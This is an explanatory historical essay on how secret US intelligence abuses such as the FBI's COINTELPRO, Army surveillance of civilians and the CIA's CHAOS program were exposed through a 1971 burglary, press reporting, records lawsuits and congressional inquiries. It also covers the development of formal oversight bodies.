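# How US intelligence abuses came to light

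## Who oversees secret programs, and what it means to discover an abuse

US intelligence agencies do most of their work in secret. Since 1970 the public has learned that some of their secret programs involved serious abuses. An abuse here is conduct that broke the law, that exceeded the program's authority, or that officials later judged improper. The evidence came out through a burglary at an FBI office in 1971, newspaper stories, lawsuits, inspectors general, congressional inquiries, and leaks, which are unauthorized disclosures by people with access to the secret.

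A common claim is that formal oversight rarely found the abuses first. Formal oversight here means the bodies that have both a legal duty to supervise intelligence and a right of access to it: congressional committees, inspectors general, a special surveillance court and a few executive-branch boards. It excludes internal review, in which an agency checks itself through compliance offices, audits and management inquiries. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what "found" and "first" mean, and on which overseers existed at the time.

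### What the agencies do, and what they may not do at home

Most of the known cases involve the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency (NSA) or the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The CIA, which Congress created in 1947, gathers intelligence abroad, mainly from human sources. It also carries out covert action, which means operations to influence conditions in other countries while hiding the American role. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, intercepts and analyzes communications and other signals. The FBI enforces federal law and hunts spies and terrorists inside the United States.

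The CIA has the oldest and bluntest limit, a founding statute that gave it no police, subpoena or law-enforcement powers and no "internal security functions". The same wording still appears in the U.S. Code's *Director of the Central Intelligence Agency*. The Rockefeller Commission's *Legal Analysis*, part of a 1975 presidential inquiry into the agency's domestic activities, concluded from this that everything the CIA does must relate in some way to foreign intelligence. People can still dispute what the limit allows, because the agency can lawfully do some things inside the country, such as maintaining the cover arrangements that its work abroad requires.

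*Executive Order 12333*, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and President George W. Bush amended in 2008, sets more detailed rules for all the agencies. It bars the CIA from electronic surveillance within the United States, except for training, testing and countermeasures against hostile surveillance. Agencies other than the FBI, including the NSA, may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic activities of "United States persons" (citizens, permanent residents, and most American organizations and companies). Before an agency uses a technique that would need a warrant in a criminal case, either in the United States or against an American abroad, the attorney general must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Electronic surveillance must also comply with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978.

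Unlike the other agencies, the FBI is responsible for domestic security, so a geographical limit would make no sense. It is instead restrained by rules about purpose and method: the Constitution, surveillance law, and guidelines from the attorney general, the first of which Edward Levi issued in 1976. Most of these rules came after the earliest scandals. In 1970 the CIA already had its statutory ban, but the FBI and the NSA had far fewer written limits, which is one reason the definition of abuse has to include conduct that officials condemned only afterwards.

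Executive Order 12333 creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. It relies on agency heads, who must report to a White House board any activities they have reason to believe are unlawful, and must give inspectors general the information they need. But a breach can't be reported until someone notices it. In *Executive Order 12333*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) quotes its adviser Steven Aftergood: "If they deviated from their own rules, how would it be discovered?"

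### The overseers

For almost thirty years after 1947, small, informal subcommittees of the armed services and appropriations committees in each house of Congress oversaw the CIA. *The Agency and the Hill* (Snider, 2008), a history published by the CIA and based partly on its classified records, describes how they worked. The chairman of the full committee picked a few trusted colleagues, and one or two staff members helped. No subcommittee had anywhere to store secret papers, so members handed them back to the CIA. The Senate Armed Services subcommittee met only once in 1951. Senator Richard Russell, its chairman for most of the 1950s and 1960s, told colleagues in 1956 that the CIA's activities "had to be taken on faith". As late as 1973, Senator John Stennis cut off the CIA director with "I don't want to know!" when the director tried to give him a full account of operations abroad, according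 to *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson, 2003).

The present oversight system began after the Church Committee, the Senate's 1975–76 investigation of the intelligence agencies. On 19 May 1976 the Senate voted 72–22 to create its Select Committee on Intelligence, and the House followed in July 1977 with a Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. Before these committees existed, Snider estimates, ten or twelve members of Congress had access to CIA information at any given time. The two committees together had 28 members and, within two years, about 70 staff.

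The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 wrote into law the agencies' duty to keep both intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". This includes reporting significant failures and significant planned activities, but the act set no criminal penalty for failing to inform the committees. It also let the president, in extraordinary circumstances, notify only the "gang of eight": the party leaders in both houses and the senior member from each party on each committee.

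Congress gave judges a role in oversight in 1978, when it established the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to review the executive branch's requests for national security wiretaps. The court rules on what government lawyers bring to it, generally without hearing an opposing side. It has no investigators of its own, so it depends heavily on the government to describe honestly how a program runs.

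Inspectors general work inside the agencies. The CIA had one from 1952, but no statute established the office, and the agency kept its reports internal and did not send them to the committees, so the early office was a form of internal review. After the Iran-contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua, a 1989 law gave the CIA a statutory inspector general. As Snider explains, the new inspector general had to report to Congress twice a year, and the committees could ask for individual reports. The director could still stop an investigation but had to tell the committees. In 2010 Congress added an inspector general for the whole intelligence community. The Justice Department's inspector general covers the FBI, and the NSA has its own.

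The executive branch has boards as well. President Eisenhower appointed a panel of outside advisers on intelligence in 1956, according to a White House history, but its job was to advise. President Ford created the Intelligence Oversight Board in 1976 to examine whether intelligence activities were legal and proper. Agency heads must report suspected violations to this board, which became part of the advisory board in 1993, according to the White House's *The President's Intelligence Advisory Board*. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2004 and later made it independent. It reviews counterterrorism programs.

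The independence of several of these bodies is in dispute as of late 2026. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that President Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general across the government. He also removed two members of the privacy board without cause, and *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urges the judges hearing the case to protect the board. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and will soon control the congressional committees. *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) sees the result as an opportunity for Congress to demand answers about the treatment of the intelligence agencies.

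### Classification and compartmentation

The US government classifies information as Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. To read classified information, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a job-related reason, which officials call a "need to know". For the most sensitive programs, the person's name must also be on an access list. Restricting each secret to named people in this way is called compartmentation, and it keeps most cleared staff from knowing that the secret exists.

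Compartmentation is meant to limit what one spy or careless employee can give away, but it also limits who can notice an abuse. A government lawyer with a Top Secret clearance may work down the corridor from a program and never hear that it exists. The program's managers chose to let in most of the people who do know. Even an inspector general with a full legal right of access has to know that there is something to ask for.

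Even within Congress, only some members see the most secret material. In 1947 the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee complained to the secretary of state, George Marshall, that the first budget for the CIA's predecessor had meant dealing with 26 people in Congress, and Marshall agreed that in future only a very few leaders should know. The select committees were less deferential, but Snider writes that in their early years they were usually willing to let the CIA limit how many of them saw especially sensitive material, or keep the documents at the agency. Gang-of-eight briefings are the most restrictive, and a senator who hears something troubling in one may have no cleared lawyer or technical expert to consult.

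### Discovery, disclosure and the full account

In an invented case, an agency starts buying American citizens' travel records from a booking company in 2010, without legal authority. In 2012 an auditor in an inspector general's office asks about a series of invoices and writes a classified memorandum. In 2014 an employee of the booking company talks to a newspaper, which prints the story. In 2016 a Senate committee publishes a long report, based on internal documents and interviews, that identifies who ordered the purchases and which lawyers approved them.

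The auditor, the newspaper and the committee can each fairly claim to have uncovered the abuse, because they did different things. The auditor made the *first discovery*, which is when someone outside the program's chain of command learns of the abuse. The newspaper made the *public disclosure*, the first credible report to the public. The committee supplied the *full account*, the later investigation that establishes what the program did, who did it and on whose authority. The *detection lag* runs from the start of the abuse to its public disclosure, so here it is four years, even though the auditor knew after two.

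In practice, the first discovery of an abuse may be recorded only in a memorandum that stays classified for decades, so the earliest publicly known discovery may not be the first. People also disagree about whether an overseer learned of an activity at all. After a press report in April 1984 revealed that the CIA had been involved in mining Nicaragua's harbors, CIA director William Casey maintained that he had informed both congressional intelligence committees, but the leaders of the Senate committee insisted that he had not.

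### What "rarely first" could mean

The claim that formal oversight rarely found abuses first could mean that overseers were rarely the first outsiders to learn of them, rarely the first to tell the public, or rarely the first to act. Acting here includes anything that might stop or correct the abuse, such as opening an inquiry, cutting off money, refusing a warrant or sending evidence to prosecutors.

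In the invented case, the inspector general's office learned of the abuse first, but the newspaper reported it two years before the Senate did. The claim therefore holds only if it is about telling the public. Whether overseers acted first depends on what happened to the auditor's memorandum. If the inspector general opened an investigation and the purchases stopped, oversight worked, though nobody outside would have known until later. If the memorandum was locked away and nobody acted on it, the newspaper story gave people their first reason to stop.

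Telling the public is the easiest of these to test, because newspaper reports are dated, but it is also the least fair test of bodies that must keep secrets. A committee that hears of an abuse in closed session cannot simply announce it, and it could do its job well without its work ever appearing in the press.

Learning of an abuse is closer to what most people mean by "found", but it requires evidence about what a few people secretly knew, and it covers two situations that should be kept separate. When an agency briefs a committee on its own misconduct, the reporting rules have worked. There is evidence that overseers can catch a program whose managers keep quiet only when they uncover something the agency did not volunteer. Acting on an abuse probably matters most to the people it harmed. Each historical case therefore needs separate answers about who learned of the abuse, who told the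 public and who acted, and there is no reason to expect the three answers to match.

### Why 1976 is a dividing line

Before 1976 formal oversight barely existed. Snider notes that the only law about the CIA's dealings with Congress was the Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974, which required that committees be told about covert action but not about the agency's other work. There was no surveillance court and no independent CIA inspector general. Johnson calls the years from 1947 to 1974 the "Era of Trust", and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* describes the old subcommittees' responsibility as nominal. These overseers rarely found abuses, but their record is poor evidence of what a committee with staff, files and legal rights can do.

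It would also be odd to count abuses against committees that were created because of them. Congress and President Ford built much of the present system in response to abuses that had already become public. *Intelligence Reform Mid 1970s*, an article from the CIA's own journal, argues that neither the Rockefeller Commission nor the Church Committee would have existed without the stories on CIA domestic surveillance that the reporter Seymour Hersh published in the *New York Times* in December 1974.

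Some early overseers did know about possible abuses. In 1973 William Colby, then awaiting confirmation as CIA director, told the chairmen of both armed services committees and the head of the House CIA subcommittee about an internal collection of the agency's possible misdeeds. By Snider's account, they all agreed that it should not become public, and it stayed secret for another year and a half. Abuses stayed hidden before 1976 partly because overseers didn't know about them, but also because some overseers thought it was their job to protect the agency.

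Oversight changed over several years. In 1980 Congress required intelligence agencies to keep its intelligence committees informed of their activities in general, not only of covert action, and in 1989 it created an independent CIA inspector general. In any later case, it matters which overseers existed, and what powers they had, while the abuse was still secret.

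## Documents obtained from outside: the 1971 burglary and the lawsuits

From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran secret programs to disrupt political organizations in the United States. It called them COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", because they borrowed methods that agents used against foreign spies. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a staff report from the Senate inquiry, identifies five domestic targets: the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups, "black nationalist" organizations, and the New Left, a loose name for the student and antiwar movements of the 1960s. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired, falsely labeled group members as police informers, and encouraged violence between rival groups. The FBI applied these categories of target loosely, and its list of black nationalist "hate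 groups" included the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, Martin Luther King's nonviolent organization.

The abuses came to light over five years, first through a burglary, a newspaper and a television reporter's lawsuit rather than through any overseer, and finally through Congress. The process nearly stopped more than once.

### The break-in and the mailings

William Davidon, a physics professor at Haverford College and a leader of the antiwar movement in Philadelphia, believed that the FBI was spying on the movement and trying to wreck it. He had no proof, so he assembled a group of eight to steal evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The FBI break-in that exposed J. Edgar Hoover’s misdeeds to be honored* reports that the FBI's main Philadelphia office had too much security, so the group chose a small branch in the suburb of Media. Bonnie Raines, posing as a student interested in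 careers for women at the FBI, got an interview there and used it to look over the doors, cabinets and locks.

The burglars broke in on the night of 8 March 1971, when much of the country was following the first fight between Muhammad Ali and Joe Frazier. Keith Forsyth, who had taken a course in lock-picking, could not open a new lock on the door. He came back later, got through a second door and slowly pushed aside the filing cabinet behind it. Four others then filled suitcases with everything they could carry, which was more than 1,000 documents according to MuckRock's *Remembering the burglary that broke COINTELPRO* (2019).

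Nobody in the group had seen an FBI file before, so they risked prison without knowing whether they would find anything but routine paperwork. Within hours they had found a document urging agents to interview more dissenters because this would "enhance the paranoia" of the movement. In another, the FBI director, J. Edgar Hoover, ordered inquiries into every black student union that the FBI was not already investigating.

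Davidon decided to mail copies in batches of 10 to 14 pages, a few weeks apart, so that reporters would not focus on one revelation and neglect the rest. The first package, from the "Citizens Commission to Investigate the FBI", went to Senator George McGovern, Representative Parren Mitchell, and the reporters Tom Wicker of the *New York Times*, Jack Nelson of the *Los Angeles Times* and Betty Medsger of the *Washington Post*.

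Medsger, who was 29 and covered religion, confirmed that the documents were genuine with help from a colleague on the Justice Department beat. Attorney General John Mitchell asked the *Post* not to publish, saying disclosure could "endanger the lives" of people working on investigations, and the paper's own lawyers also advised against it. Its publisher, Katharine Graham, decided at ten in the evening to go ahead. According to the Los Angeles Times (2006), the 24 March story drew on 14 documents and described how the FBI had enlisted a police chief, letter carriers and a college switchboard operator to spy on campus and black activist groups.

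The other recipients' responses are harder to establish. Investigating Power, a website about investigative reporters, states that both of the other newspapers and both legislators returned the files to the FBI. WHYY's *Remembering the 1971 raid on the FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania* reports the same of McGovern and the *New York Times*, and attributes the returns to fear of possessing stolen property. KQED (2014) reports that McGovern condemned the burglary because he thought it would make an investigation of the FBI impossible. All of these are recollections or summaries from decades later, and several draw on Medsger, who spent years researching a book about the burglary. McGovern probably did return his copies, since that fits his public disapproval. The evidence on Representative Mitchell is thinner, because Investigating Power mentions his return of the files in half a sentence and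 gives no details.

The newspapers' conduct is better documented. Medsger told MuckRock that people at the *New York Times* looked through the files, turned them in, and did not think of writing about them until the *Post* had. She doesn't accuse them of cowardice, because Washington reporters took it for granted that intelligence agencies were entitled to their secrets, and she suspects she would have done the same if she had been in Washington longer.

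The usual account understates how many outlets besides the *Post* publicized the stolen files. The Harvard Crimson's *WBCN Broadcasts Stolen FBI Memos* reports that a Boston radio station read excerpts on air soon after midnight, hoping to get ahead of an injunction. Saris, in *Stolen Reports Reveal FBI Undercover Activities*, wrote that same month that an antiwar organization called Resist had received 12 documents by mail and passed them to the newspapers and legislators, which conflicts with Medsger's account of direct mailings. In People's World's *Brave activists who broke into FBI office in ’71 remembered*, a reporter also remembers receiving an envelope and publishing a story. The burglars had probably sent more packets than the five that most accounts mention. The number of packets mattered because the attorney general could pressure one publisher but had little hope of recovering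 every copy. Saris reports that the attorney general considered going to court, then settled for a request.

### The word on the routing slip

The March stories were about surveillance, and the disruption programs were still secret. A later batch of documents mailed to Medsger included a routing slip, a cover sheet for internal circulation, marked "COINTELPRO". She used the documents behind it in an article but did not look into the term. Much later, she learned from the FBI's file on the burglary that Hoover and his senior officials had panicked on the day the article appeared, because they realized that anyone who had those documents also had the slip.

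On 27 April 1971 the FBI ended the programs "for security reasons". The Church Committee attributes the decision to the threat of public exposure, and it found that many abusive domestic operations ended only once Congress or the press had exposed them or seemed about to. So the burglary had its greatest effect on what the FBI did before anyone outside understood what the burglars had found. The termination order still let field offices propose similar actions case by case, and the committee later identified three. The FBI had first told the committee that there were none, then produced two, and the committee's staff found the third.

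Congress declined to investigate in April 1971. For about a year the slip was available to anyone who looked, and the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee had a copy in their office. Carl Stern, who covered the Justice Department for NBC, saw it there in 1972 while leafing through papers as he waited for something else. Eddington's *Happy FBI Burglary Day*, citing Medsger's book, dates this to March; The Philadelphia Inquirer dates it to the summer. In the document attached to the slip, FBI headquarters suggested sending anonymous letters to college administrators who were reluctant to act against the New Left. Stern wanted to know what COINTELPRO was, but no official would tell him.

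The Freedom of Information Act, which Congress passed in 1966, allows anyone to request federal records and to sue if an agency refuses. The agency must then persuade a judge that one of the law's exemptions applies. The act was weak in its early years, and Hoover had ordered his officials never to release anything under it. Stern's requests failed repeatedly, and he sued early in 1973. Judge Barrington Parker read a small sample of the documents in private and ruled for him that September. His opinion in *Stern v. Richardson* (Parker, 1973) described the case as an attempt to compel disclosure of "several documents" about an FBI program, which suggests how little Stern could specify.

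Stern got four pages, one of which revealed that there had been at least seven COINTELPROs. NBC broadcast his report on 6 December 1973, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1973*, seventeen years after the first program began. The *Post* had told its readers in March 1971 that the FBI was watching dissenters, but not that it had a formal program for breaking up their marriages and organizations. Counting that story as the public disclosure would make the detection lag less than fifteen years.

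Stern sued again for the operational files. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he received 50,000 pages in 1974, but that November a congressman closely involved spoke only of "a number of memoranda", so much of the material may have come out later. Some targets asked for their own files. In one case, the Office of Legal Counsel's *FOIA Appeal from Denial of Access to FBI COINTELPRO Files* advised the Justice Department to give a lawyer the records on his client, the Arizona State professor Morris Starsky, even though an exemption technically covered them.

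### From four pages to a full account

William Saxbe became attorney general in January 1974, a month after the broadcast, and heard about the programs in his first briefings. He asked Henry Petersen, head of the Criminal Division, to lead a study by a committee of four people from that division and three from the FBI. *COINTELPRO* (Silberman, 1974), a packet of draft press answers that the deputy attorney general sent to the White House, gives the study's main figures: FBI offices submitted 3,208 proposals, headquarters approved 2,340, and the committee could identify a result in 516 cases. The draft describes most of the activity as legitimate and the improprieties as "isolated".

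This internal review had an obvious weakness, because Petersen's committee read summaries prepared by the FBI rather than the COINTELPRO files themselves. Medsger thinks the summaries did not reflect how serious the documents were.

Congress did worse in 1974 than one might expect, since the programs' existence was already public. Attorney General Saxbe, who was sympathetic, told the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on FBI oversight about the findings of abuse, and its members unanimously asked him to withhold the report for the time being. Silberman drafted a reply for Saxbe professing not to know why.

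The House tried harder but made almost no progress. *FBI Counterintelligence Programs*, the record of a House Judiciary Committee hearing that November, reports that the committee's chairman, Peter Rodino, asked Congress's audit agency in June to review FBI operations. Nearly six months later, the auditors still had no access. Rodino also requested the Petersen report in June. He wrote again in July and August to request a briefing for the subcommittee responsible for constitutional rights, but got no reply to either letter. Saxbe briefed him on 11 November and agreed to brief the subcommittee's leaders the following Saturday. The *Washington Star-News* published the whole story that Saturday morning.

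Saxbe released an edited version of the report two days later. When the subcommittee met on 20 November, Representative Charles Wiggins moved to close the hearing, but the motion failed on a 4–4 tie. Don Edwards, the subcommittee's chairman and a former FBI agent, said that the stolen files had first drawn its attention to the matter and that Stern's suit had then brought out the memoranda. The Justice Department gave a similar account. Silberman's draft answers twice state that COINTELPRO came to light through the burglary, and one suggests that a former attorney general could have "read about it in the papers". This makes the 1971 exposure sound much more complete than it was.

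The full account came from the Church Committee, which the Senate set up in January 1975. Its staff studied more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents, took sworn testimony from many of the agents who had run the programs, and interviewed several of the targets. They counted 2,370 approved actions, slightly more than the earlier figure, and learned of five operations that Petersen's committee had missed. Saxbe's draft statement had described isolated excesses, but the Church Committee described a "sophisticated vigilante operation" aimed at preventing people from exercising their rights to speech and association.

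The committee's work also suggests that the burglars were not the first outsiders to learn of the FBI's programs. The FBI gave the committee documents indicating that several attorneys general, advisers to presidents, the Cabinet in 1958 and members of a House appropriations subcommittee had at least some notice of the programs against the Communist Party and the Klan. The subcommittee's members, who had some oversight role, had heard something of these programs more than a decade before the burglary. The information officials received was usually indirect and left out the dangerous techniques, and the FBI could not show that it had told anyone outside about the other three programs. There is no record that any of these officials asked for more information. They knew what the FBI had volunteered, so oversight did not uncover the programs, but ignorance alone does not explain why officials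 stayed silent for fifteen years.

Medsger thinks the story would not have come out if any one of these steps had failed. She is hardly a neutral judge, but the record mostly supports her. If the burglars had mailed the files only to Congress, they might well have gone back to the FBI. The *Post*'s stories led to calls for an investigation, but Congress declined to conduct one. The word "COINTELPRO" went unexamined until Stern came across it by chance. His four pages proved that the programs existed but contained very little about what agents had done under them. The Petersen report supplied totals, but it relied on the FBI's own account of what it had done.

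The best reason to doubt that the burglary and lawsuits were needed to expose COINTELPRO is that the Church Committee might have found it anyway. The Hersh stories that prompted the committee were about the CIA and did not depend on the slip. But by 1975 the Senate's investigators had the program's name to ask about and an earlier report to check, and even so the FBI's first answer about continuing operations was wrong. Without the name, they could only have asked a secretive agency, in general terms, what else it had done.

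### What people know when they sue

As Stern's case shows, a judge can force an agency to hand over documents that it would never have released voluntarily, and these are usually better evidence than anyone's recollection. But a requester has to describe the records, which is difficult when the program is secret. Stern had only a single word to go on, which he had because of the burglary. Lawsuits will therefore probably confirm and extend what people already suspect, and seldom reveal an abuse that nobody suspected.

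Other suits of the period also began with a disclosure. In *Ervin Hearings on Privacy--V*, Ervin attributes a Chicago case over Army surveillance of civilians to revelations by John O'Brien, who had gone public about Army intelligence activities the previous December.

A records request revealed the extent of the FBI's investigation of the Committee in Solidarity with the People of El Salvador (CISPES), although the investigation itself was already known. CISPES opposed the Reagan administration's policy in Central America, and the FBI investigated it in the early 1980s as a suspected supporter of terrorism. In February 1987 an FBI informant, Frank Varelli, testified about the operation before the same House subcommittee that had held the COINTELPRO hearing, still under Edwards. In January 1988 the Center for Constitutional Rights, a legal advocacy group, released FBI files that it had obtained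 through the request. They showed that the inquiry had spread to field offices across the country and had taken in many other organizations, and the story became a national scandal. The requesters had known that the FBI targeted CISPES, but not how far the investigation had gone. Congress seems not to have known either, and its fuller inquiries came after the files were public.

The largest of these cases concerned prisoners in American custody abroad. In October 2003, press reports of harsh interrogations and prisoner deaths in Afghanistan prompted the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several other groups to request records on the treatment of detainees. They sued in June 2004, five weeks after CBS broadcast leaked photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The photographs made the suit more urgent, and they meant the groups already knew a great deal about what had happened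 in at least one place. The suit eventually produced more than 100,000 pages, including autopsy reports, legal opinions that had approved the CIA's methods, and emails in which FBI agents described what they had seen interrogators do at Guantánamo Bay. Some of this was new to the public, and the records made it much harder to blame the abuse on a few guards at one prison.

The suits for the surveillance court's opinions are the most instructive because they show what happens when plaintiffs know only that a secret exists. In 2011 Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, two members of the Senate intelligence committee, warned publicly that the government had a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act and that Americans would be shocked to learn of it, but they could not say what it was. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records that October. In 2012 it sued again,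 this time for an opinion in which the court had found some surveillance unconstitutional. Wyden had persuaded the government to acknowledge that this opinion existed.

Neither suit had obtained the central documents by June 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden's leaks appeared in the press. The government released the opinion in August and hundreds of pages on the Patriot Act in September. The suits still mattered, because they gave the government a court deadline and produced official texts when the public had seen only leaked ones. But those texts seem unlikely to have come out that year without Snowden. In this case the overseers had known first, but they could only hint that there was something worth suing for.

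Lawsuits seeking damages or an order to stop a program face further obstacles. The government can ask a judge to dismiss a case that would expose state secrets. In 2013, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the agency was probably intercepting their communications.

### Lawsuits that found something new

One exception grew out of the Media burglary. The FBI put some 200 agents on the case and never caught anyone, but its search put heavy pressure on Philadelphia's antiwar groups. In July 1971 several of them sued the attorney general and Hoover for harassment. They knew about the surveillance because they were living with it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Philadelphia Resistance v. Mitchell*, the government claimed that its files were privileged, and the judge inspected the investigative records himself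 before ordering answers to some of the plaintiffs' questions. The exchange of evidence revealed unlawful searches and wiretaps and led to two more lawsuits. The government settled in 1974, agreeing to pay costs and to stop any surveillance or harassment of the plaintiffs.

The plaintiff in one of the two later suits, *Forsyth v. Kleindienst*, was Keith Forsyth, the burglars' lock-picker, whose part in the break-in was not yet publicly known. When his case reached the Supreme Court in 1985, the justices gave a slightly different account of how he had learned of the wiretap. In 1972, as a defendant in a federal criminal case, Forsyth had asked the government to disclose any electronic surveillance of him. It admitted that it had overheard him on a warrantless tap of someone else's telephone. The telephone was Davidon's. Attorney General Mitchell had authorized the tap, which ended in January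 1971, two months before the burglary.

On either account, the wiretap came to light through litigation, without a leak. Forsyth could ask a general question about himself, without naming a program or describing a document, and the law required the government to answer. That is a considerable advantage over a records request, but this route is open mainly to people whom the government is already prosecuting or who can show some injury. It also revealed only one wiretap, not a program.

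The Socialist Workers Party got further with its suit against the FBI, which it filed in 1973, when its members had good reason to think that agents were watching them. The case ran for more than a decade. In March 1976, files that the FBI had surrendered in the suit showed that its agents had burgled the party's New York offices 92 times between 1960 and 1966. The Senate inquiry had revealed the previous autumn that the FBI carried out such break-ins against domestic groups, but the scale of the burglaries against this small party, which the FBI conceded had never engaged in organized violence, was still secret. Less than two years before the March disclosure, Silberman had drafted the answer "To the best of my knowledge, no" for the attorney general in case a reporter asked whether COINTELPRO had involved illegal entries.

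## Reporters and their sources, 1970 to 1986

People who sue for records usually have to know something already. A reporter can start with less, such as a description from one person who has seen a program, and then check it with others. This is roughly how the public learned that the Army was keeping files on civilians and that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The Iran-contra affair was exposed differently, after a plane crash and an article in a foreign magazine. American reporters had already published much of the story, but officials had denied it and Congress had believed the officials.

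### The Army's files on civilians

In early 1968 Christopher Pyle, a captain who taught at the Army's intelligence school in Maryland, had to give a class on domestic intelligence reports. Nobody had told him what to say, so he read up on past riots and advised his students to find street maps and check bridge heights. Pyle recalled in American RadioWorks' *Chris Pyle* that a young officer came up to him afterwards, suggested that Pyle didn't know much about the subject, and offered to arrange a briefing at the Army Intelligence Command, across the post.

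There Pyle saw thirteen teletype machines printing reports on any demonstration of twenty people or more. About 1,500 agents in 300 offices sent in the reports, in addition to their main job of checking people for security clearances. In a steel cage, he opened a book of police-style photographs and found one of Ralph Abernathy, Martin Luther King's deputy. A punch card recorded a speech that Arlo Tatum, who advised conscientious objectors, had given at the University of Oklahoma. On the way out, Pyle told a colleague that he would write an article when he left the Army.

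He left that July. The *New York Times* turned the article down, according to Common Dreams (2020), but the *Washington Monthly* ran it in January 1970 and 41 newspapers carried it afterwards. The American Scholar's *Spies Among Us* dates the program to 1965, about five years before the article exposed it. Senator Sam Ervin, who led the later investigation, traced the Army's domestic intelligence work back to 1940, so the delay could also be counted as much longer.

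Pyle was apparently the first outsider to learn of the program and the first to tell the public, if an Army intelligence instructor counts as an outsider. He had no part in the surveillance, was outside the program's chain of command, and heard of it only because he had given a bad lecture. The Army's civilian leaders may have understood less about the program than he did. Pyle later interviewed several of them and concluded that until about November 1969 they thought the reports came secondhand from the FBI. They were still uneasy, and in the spring of 1969 they asked the Justice Department to relieve the Army of the work. By Pyle's account, Attorney General John Mitchell and his aides decided to keep it going.

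*Reflections on the Senate Investigation of Army Surveillance* (Baskir, 1974) is an inside account of what Congress did next, written by the chief counsel of Ervin's Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights. According to Baskir, the Army's general counsel, Robert Jordan, sent the same long, reassuring letter to every legislator who inquired, and most of them dropped the matter. Ervin had asked sixteen specific questions and noticed that Jordan had given details on none of them. Pyle, who had come to Washington looking for a legislator to take up the case, was already helping Ervin's staff interpret the Army's answers.

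Ervin's subcommittee had no special responsibility for intelligence. It took up the subject partly because a staff member's English neighbor, who was taking citizenship classes, challenged him to reconcile Pyle's article with what the government was teaching her class. The Armed Services Committee did have special responsibility for intelligence, and in Baskir's account one of its members, Strom Thurmond, asked the main witness against the Army tough questions.

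In July 1970 Pyle published a second article, on what he called the Army's "plausible denials". Such denials had misled Jordan himself. He had told Congress that certain computers did not exist, because his subordinates had told him so, and then came across them on an inspection. Ervin planned hearings for the fall but canceled them for lack of time. Baskir later thought this was lucky, because after nine months of work his staff still had no real idea how large the program was.

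Elected officials learned that the Army had been watching them after NBC broadcast a documentary about Army surveillance of civilians on 1 December 1970. John O'Brien, a former Army intelligence sergeant in Chicago, saw it and wrote to the network and to the politicians who had appeared. He told them that the Army was watching ordinary critics of the war and elected officials as well as people involved in riots. Senator Sam Ervin did not want to rely on an unknown witness, so Christopher Pyle and a reporter went to Chicago and questioned O'Brien over 36 hours. On 16 December Ervin told the Senate that the Army had reportedly targeted some 800 people in Illinois alone, including Senator Adlai Stevenson III, Representative Abner Mikva and a former governor.

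The secretary of the Army denied that the Army had ever investigated the three politicians. He relied on a three-day check in which the Army questioned O'Brien's commanding officer and the senior civilian in his unit. Two months later, just before its witnesses were due to testify, the Army admitted it had found a file on Stevenson.

Edward Sohier, one of the less famous witnesses at the hearings of February and March 1971, explained how such denials came about. According to the Congressional Record, he had been the only enlisted man on the task force that handled congressional inquiries about the program. He testified that the task force had tried to conceal information from the Army's civilian officials or mislead them. The officials who answered legislators' letters were therefore sincere, but their subordinates were deceiving them.

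The full account came from the Army's printouts. William Rehnquist, then an assistant attorney general, held copies for a lawsuit and gave the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights a stack more than four feet high. Baskir was surprised at how readily he cooperated. Pyle remembers it less kindly, because the documents arrived only after the hearings, when they could no longer embarrass anyone there. The subcommittee's staff used these papers to write *Army Surveillance of Civilians* (1972), which describes separate collections at almost every major Army command in the country. One headquarters in Texas reported the equivalent of 100,000 file cards on "personalities of interest". The Pentagon refused to declassify the report for over a year, until an official read it in less than two hours and cleared it.

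Ervin wrote in the preface that neither the Pentagon's civilian officials nor Congress had any routine way to review the Army's surveillance until former agents spoke out. By then the surveillance had largely stopped. Pyle thinks the Army shut it down in the summer of 1970 because it knew hearings were coming. The FBI ended COINTELPRO for a similar reason in the spring of 1971.

Pyle had waited until he was a civilian, which limited what the Army could do to him. He says that the Army added his name to President Nixon's list of enemies for punitive tax audits, and that the auditors found his wife had overpaid by $154. A serving soldier in the Pentagon office handling the investigation took a much greater risk by secretly keeping the subcommittee informed during the first half of 1971. The staff called him "Yellow-pants", after the slacks he wore off duty, which Baskir concedes was a poor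 choice of alias.

The courts were less help. Tatum, whose punch card Pyle had seen, was the lead plaintiff in a suit to stop the surveillance. The trial judge ruled that the plaintiffs had no evidence of harm. They replied that they had none because they could not see the Army's files. They lost in the Supreme Court by one vote in 1972. Rehnquist, who had handed over the printouts before joining the Court, voted with the majority.

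### The family jewels

In August 1967 the CIA's counterintelligence staff began looking for foreign links to the American antiwar movement. Richard Helms, the director at the time, said the program's code name, CHAOS, came from a routine list of words and meant nothing. A CIA study in 1968 found no convincing evidence that foreign Communists controlled student dissidents or gave them significant money, but the program ran for almost six more years. The CIA put agents into radical groups so that the agents would have credentials for spying abroad, and they also reported on the Americans they met. *Letter From Director of Central Intelligence Colby to President Ford* lists a total of 9,944 files on Americans.

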